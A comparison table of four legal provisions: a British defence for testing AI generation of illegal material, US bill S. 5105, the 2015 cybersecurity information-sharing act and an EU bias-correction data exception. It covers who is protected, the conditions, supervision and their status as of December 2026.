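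| Question | British testing defence | S. 5105 | 2015 cybersecurity act | EU exception for sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected conduct | Testing whether AI can create listed illegal material | Sharing information and help on six risks; joint delays and limits | Sharing cyber threat indicators, defensive measures and related help | Using sensitive data to detect and correct bias |
| Who qualifies | Testers authorised by the Secretary of State | Any two or more non-federal entities | Private companies | Providers and users of AI systems and models |
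| Main conditions | Left to regulations; may include fees | Good faith, exclusive purpose and internal controls; prior notice for delays | A cybersecurity purpose | Strict necessity, security, no access by others, and deletion |
| Burden of proof | Left to regulations | On the companies | Not stated in the antitrust clause | On the company, if an authority investigates |
| Supervisor | Secretary of State | Justice Department, and courts if someone sues | Courts, if someone sues | Data-protection authorities |
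| End of protection | No expiry date; authorisations can be withdrawn | No expiry date | Last known extension ran to 30 September 2026; past exchanges stay protected | No expiry date, but each set of data must be deleted |
| Position in early December 2026 | Power in force, but apparently no regulations | Not law; last recorded action was referral to committee | Depends on a further extension | In force, and widened in July 2026 |
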